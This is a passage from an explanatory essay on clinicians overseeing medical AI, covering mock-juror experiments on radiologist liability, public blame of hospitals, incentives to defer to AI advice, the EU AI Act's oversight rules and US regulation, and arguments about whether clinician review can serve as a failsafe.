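Auditors need a reason to keep paying attention, because only about 1 in 950 of these cases contains a serious error. In a study outside medicine, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's chats with students for three months (*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, 2026). The tutors disliked the repetition and doubted that their feedback made any difference. The researchers added a tool for filtering conversations, which made the work more interesting, but the tutors still had those doubts. A hospital could tell its auditors what changed because of each error they found, and plant a few known errors to measure how many they miss.

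## Who is blamed, and what the rules require of the supervising clinician

In every form of joint supervision, some errors get past the clinician and harm a patient. A jury, a regulator or the public may then judge whether the clinician should have caught the error. Clinicians know this, so the blame they expect can affect how they respond to a system's advice before anything goes wrong.

### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

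Bernstein and colleagues tested whether the way a radiologist uses AI changes how people judge the radiologist's mistake. Their experiment appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, after a preprint titled *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*. They asked 282 people to judge an invented lawsuit. In the case, a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms has a CT scan in an emergency department to check for bleeding in the brain. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient receives t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

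About half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI's result and then with it. In the single-reading version, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-reading version. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

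The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, and had two chances to see the bleed in the second. Jurors may have felt that two readings showed more care than one. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests instead that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine, which is an odd explanation because the radiologist overruled the machine in both versions.

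Knowing the AI's error rate also seems to make people more sympathetic to the radiologist. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a healthcare news outlet, that this happened in some of the team's other experiments. A juror who hears only that the AI was right about this patient may assume that it is usually right. The radiologist's decision to dismiss a flag is much easier to understand if the juror knows that 19 of every 20 flags are false, as in the earlier breast-screening example.

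### How involved the physician was

*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), by Choi, Kim and colleagues, reports two studies of how people react to a hospital after a patient is harmed. In the first, 299 participants, nearly all British, considered harm involving an AI alone, a physician alone, or both together. They held the hospital most responsible when the AI had worked alone (average rating 5.80), less when a physician had worked with it (5.10), and least when a physician had worked alone (4.67).

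The second study, with 602 participants, divided collaboration into autonomous, sequential and interactive types. The physician was least involved in the autonomous type and most involved in the interactive type. Higher ratings in the table mean a worse reaction to the hospital.

| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of a complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
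| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

A physician's presence did little to protect the hospital unless the physician interacted with the AI. Ratings for autonomous and sequential collaboration did not differ significantly from those for AI alone. Interactive collaboration lowered the ratings for responsibility and complaints to about the level for a physician alone. Its effect on legal action is less certain, because its rating of 4.09 did not differ significantly from the rating for AI alone or for a physician alone.

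These participants were reacting to a description of the physician's involvement, so a hospital could reduce complaints by making review look thorough, whether or not it catches more errors. All three outcomes concern the hospital, so they don't show whether blame shifted from the hospital to the physician. It may have, since surveys cited in *From Assistance to Autonomy* found that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians are more inclined to blame developers and institutions.

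### When deferring is the safer choice

Suppose a clinician disagrees with a system and wants to avoid blame. If p is the probability that the system is right, the clinician expects less blame from following it whenever

p × (penalty for overruling a correct system) > (1 − p) × (penalty for following a wrong one)

If the penalty for following a wrong system equals the penalty for overruling a correct one, the clinician follows the system when it is more than 50% likely to be right. This is also best for patients if both mistakes do equal harm. If overruling a correct system brings three times the penalty, the clinician follows any advice that is more than 25% likely to be right. In 100 disagreements where the system has a 30% chance of being right, following it produces 70 wrong decisions and overruling it produces 30, but a clinician who knew this would still expect a smaller total penalty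 from following it.

The AI was right in both versions of Bernstein's experiment, so the experiment doesn't show that the penalties are unequal. Some evidence suggests that following advice is fairly safe, at least when the advice is conventional. *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites work in which mock jurors did not judge clinicians more harshly for following AI advice that matched standard care.

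*Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) describes a paper from Medical Protection, a UK organisation that defends clinicians against claims. The paper warns that a clinician who rejects an appropriate output from an automated system could face allegations of negligence, while one who follows an inappropriate output could become a "liability sink", the obvious target for a damages claim.

A clinician's incentive to defer to the system probably depends on what it advises. An endocrinologist who orders a needless biopsy because software flagged a nodule is unlikely to be sued, but one who dismisses the flag and misses a cancer might well be. If the software finds nothing but the endocrinologist is worried, ordering the biopsy is still legally safer, even though it means overruling the software. Fear of blame would then make clinicians defer to alarms more than to reassurance, which would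 add needless tests but do less to increase missed cancers.

A double reading could weaken the incentive to defer to an alarm. Jurors found a breach about 30% less often after two readings than after one. If the penalty for overruling a correct system fell by the same proportion, from 3 times the penalty for following a wrong one to 2.1 times, the clinician would follow the system only when it was more than 32% likely to be right. In the example above, the clinician would overrule it.

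According to AJMC, nobody knows whether a double reading also protects a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. Suppose a radiologist records a bleed, then deletes it because the AI saw nothing. The record would show that the radiologist had been right and changed the answer, which jurors might find hard to forgive. A double reading also takes time, and in the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first were no more accurate than those who saw the AI's analysis first. A hospital could adopt double reading mainly to protect its radiologists.

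Giving clinicians more responsibility does not necessarily make them check better. In Liu and Wu's experiment, telling physicians that they were fully responsible barely changed their accuracy.

### From a questionnaire to a courtroom

In a real case, lawyers for both sides argue over whether the radiologist did what a competent colleague would have done. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) explains that courts generally rely on experts to compare the clinician's actions with the accepted standard of care. Bernstein's participants read a short account and answered yes or no. An expert who testified that most radiologists would have missed this bleed could easily have changed their answers.

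To win a negligence claim, the patient must also show that the breach of duty caused the harm, which can be difficult when the patient arrived with serious symptoms. The participants knew from the start that the AI had been right and that the patient had suffered brain damage, so hindsight may have made the bleed seem more obvious than it was. Real jurors also judge with hindsight, but unlike the participants, they hear a defence.

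Individual answers can also understate or overstate the effect on a jury. If 12 jurors were drawn at random from people like these participants, at least 7 would initially find a breach in about 94% of cases after a single reading and 47% after a double reading. The gap between single and double readings would grow from 22 points among individuals to 47 among juries. But deliberation could change either jury's view, and the parties may settle before a jury hears the case.

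The experiments are better evidence about which facts people consider relevant than about who would win a lawsuit. For now, clinicians are acting on predictions about liability. Healthcare in Europe reports that Shefali Patil and colleagues expect liability to depend on whom society considers at fault, which could require physicians to know exactly when to trust an AI. The researchers warn that this demand could itself cause burnout and errors.

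### What the rules ask for besides a person

The four conditions for effective oversight introduced earlier (knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene) are a useful test of these rules. They come from a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen. According to the Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program, they should apply from the decision to buy a system to the decision to retire it.

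Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

Hospitals must also designate qualified people to supervise each high-risk system and give them the authority and technical means to adapt or deactivate it, according to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* applies the requirements to software that rules out prostate cancer on MRI scans. The software sends uncertain scans for manual review, but users must also be able to override it and send a case to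 a radiologist, for example when image quality is poor.

Article 14 requires much more than the presence of a person, but Giorgetti and colleagues point out that it gives no detailed guidance on how to make oversight effective. It sets no minimum time per case and does not require hospitals to measure how many errors their overseers catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since planted errors still misled the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's study. The compliance guide recommends dashboards that explain the AI's output and structured procedures for overriding it. But explanations rarely helped clinicians spot wrong advice in the experiments described earlier, and a longer override procedure might discourage overrides.

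None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until then, those devices remain under the EU's medical device regulation, which does not specifically require human oversight.

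In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from device regulation. One condition is that the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on it. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The exemption could cover software that advises on drug interactions, but not the thyroid tool, because software that analyses medical images can't qualify.

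| Condition for effective oversight | EU AI Act, once the duties apply | US exemption for decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits | The software must let clinicians review the basis for its advice |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum |
| Authority | Overseers must have authority to override | Left to the hospital |
| Ability to intervene | The design must allow people to reverse an output or stop the system | Assumed, because the software only advises |

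A developer can meet the American condition by displaying the guideline and patient data behind a recommendation, even if no clinician reads them. Neither law guarantees clinicians time to read them. Time is also what a hospital is most likely to cut, because it pays for every extra minute.

### Safety rules and liability

The AI Act doesn't determine who pays when a patient is harmed. Giorgetti and colleagues distinguish safety rules, which are meant to prevent harm, from liability rules, which provide compensation afterwards. But when a safety rule names an overseer, a court also has an obvious person to hold liable.

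They describe a clinic that buys an accurate system for detecting sepsis or planning cancer treatment. Its physicians no longer assess patients fully and only approve or flag the system's suggestions. Because this takes less time, the clinic gives each physician more patients, and the physicians end up accepting suggestions without thinking. The clinic created the problem, but because each approval carries a physician's name, a patient's lawyer can most easily trace the decision to the physician.

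A court can divide liability among several parties, though Giorgetti and colleagues worry that the physician's share may still exceed their actual control over the decision. Suing the developer can be difficult in England and Wales. Phillips explains that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act. The Act would cover AI inside a smart fridge but probably not a standalone diagnostic program. The patient could still sue for negligence, which is flexible but requires proof of what the developer did wrong. The law is not entirely settled, and the Law Commission plans to review it.

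The American Medical Association's policy is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. Under this policy, the developer would usually be liable for harm from a hidden software fault, and a clinic that allows 20 seconds per review would be liable for harm that results from that limit.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar problem in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

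The prosecution of the Vanderbilt nurse only partly fits this description. The hospital's cabinets made her mistake easy, but she could have read the name on the vial. The description better fits a clinician who approves a risk score without being able to check it.

The studies by Choi and colleagues complicate Elish's idea of the crumple zone. People blamed the hospital more when AI was involved, so the hospital did not simply escape blame. That blame dropped after interactive collaboration. Participants may have shifted it to the physician, which would fit Elish's idea, but they might equally have felt that the hospital had acted more responsibly. A study that measured blame of the physician, the hospital and the developer together could distinguish between these explanations.

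### The argument that clinician review can't be a failsafe

Toro-Tobon and colleagues start from the fact that clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention. Overseeing software adds to that work. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* notes that clinicians make hundreds of decisions a day. Reviewing 200 outputs for one minute each would take more than three hours. This part of the argument is strong, but software can also free time. In the Swedish screening trial, it cut readings by 44%. A hospital can use the time saved for review or for more patients.

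They also argue that clinicians must judge "black box" systems whose reasoning they can't follow, and interpret each output in light of the patient's medical, cultural and moral circumstances. Opacity matters less when the clinician can check the answer in another way. An endoscopist doesn't need to know why software marked a polyp, because they can move the camera closer and look. Opacity matters more for a score that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate tomorrow, because the clinician can't yet see whether the prediction is right.

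The argument's main premise is that the policy assumes clinicians can reliably detect and correct a complex system's errors while caring for patients. Experiments with wrong advice give good reason to doubt that they can. Participants in Choudhury's study accepted half of the wrong recommendations, though a check that stops the other half is still worth having. The argument shows that review is not a failsafe, but it doesn't establish how much review is worth in a particular clinic.

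Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that the policy shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Whether it does depends on law and business as well as on clinicians' attention. If courts held developers liable for errors that clinicians failed to catch, responsibility need not shift to clinicians, even if they were poor at catching errors.

*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a *Lancet* viewpoint, reaches a similar conclusion through different arguments. It argues that AI can amplify existing inequities at unprecedented scale, because one biased system may affect patients in hundreds of hospitals. It also argues that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer misses harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and that clinicians' working conditions prevent them from questioning AI outputs properly.

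Even a perfectly attentive clinician may see too few patients to detect a system's bias alone. Suppose a system misses 10% of cases of a disease overall, but 30% in a group that makes up 2% of patients. A clinician who sees 1,000 patients, 5% of whom have the disease, will see about one sick patient from that group. If the system misses that patient, the clinician can't tell whether the cause was chance or bias. A hospital network with 200 such clinicians would see about 200 of these patients. The system would miss about 60 of them, compared with the 20 expected from its overall miss rate, and that difference would be hard to explain by chance.

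Somebody therefore has to look for patterns across many patients, which is why Gaube and colleagues propose separate layers of oversight. A radiologist corrects a report for the patient at hand, while others monitor the system's performance over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign it. A bedside clinician can't do the others' work, however much time they have.

According to the viewpoint, clinicians in many low- and middle-income countries have so many patients that continuous human oversight is unrealistic and may increase risk. The Kenyan clinics avoided part of this problem by having software check clinicians' decisions instead, though clinicians still had to judge its alerts.

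W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, makes the legal version of the argument in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026). Central bodies such as the FDA can review a product, and hospitals can test it locally, but much of the governance falls to the individual clinician. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that he considers this reliance on clinicians excessive. It also cites an American Medical Association study in which two-thirds of health professionals used AI and many wanted "increased oversight", though that answer doesn't show whether they wanted to do the overseeing themselves.

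### What would be lost without the clinician

One reply to these critics is that clinicians can draw on knowledge the system lacks. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* mentions their situational awareness and clinical experience, and Giorgetti and colleagues add the patient's preferences and values. Suppose software correctly flags a thyroid nodule as suspicious, but the patient is 88, has advanced heart failure and doesn't want an operation. The endocrinologist may still be right to skip the biopsy.

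Clinicians can know what a patient wants, which is a good reason to keep them in the decision but a weaker reason to expect them to find faults in the software. Knowing a patient's wishes doesn't help anyone notice that an update has made a sepsis score less accurate.

Patients also want someone to answer for the decision. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a patient in a focus group said of responsibility, "There has to be a physician behind it." In a survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. The physicians in the prostate cancer study accepted that they remained responsible, but objected that they had no control over how the systems worked.

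*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to find out who is answerable, ask that person to reconsider, understand the reasons for the decision and obtain a remedy for avoidable harm. A physician could explain and reconsider the decision while the hospital or developer paid the compensation. This would give patients the person they ask for without making the physician take the blame for failures largely outside the physician's control.

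Patients would also need their clinic to offer reasonable care without AI. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* points out that a right to refuse AI means little otherwise.

### Whether better conditions would be enough

The critics mostly describe review as it is now, and a hospital could improve it. To give the endocrinologist with the flagged nodule the knowledge to judge the flag, the hospital could provide figures on how often the tool's flags are wrong for similar nodules. To give them time, it could lengthen the appointment whenever they disagree with the tool. They would have authority if rejecting a flag took no more paperwork than accepting it, and the ability to intervene if they could repeat the scan or ask a colleague before deciding.

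These conditions are probably necessary, but the trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests they may not be sufficient. Its physicians had training in AI, ample time and full authority to reject the advice, yet planted errors still misled them. The trial doesn't refute van de Sande and colleagues, because general training in AI differs from knowing where a particular system fails. But it does mean that a hospital should measure how many wrong outputs its clinicians catch instead of assuming that these conditions guarantee good review.

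Abulibdeh and colleagues propose changing the institutions as well. They would treat AI output as one contribution to a clinical discussion, give communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

Moving liability from clinicians to hospitals could give hospitals a reason to pay for better working conditions. Suppose a hospital spends $50,000 a year to give clinicians two extra minutes on each of 10,000 flagged cases, and this prevents one missed cancer that would have led to a $500,000 claim. The extra time saves the hospital money if it would have had to pay the claim, but if the clinician's own insurer would have paid, the hospital saves $50,000 by leaving the workload as it is.

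Many hospitals already pay for their employees' negligence, so this change would affect them less than the example suggests. Making developers liable might matter more, because they could no longer count on a clinician's signature to avoid paying for a fault that neither the clinician nor the hospital could have found.
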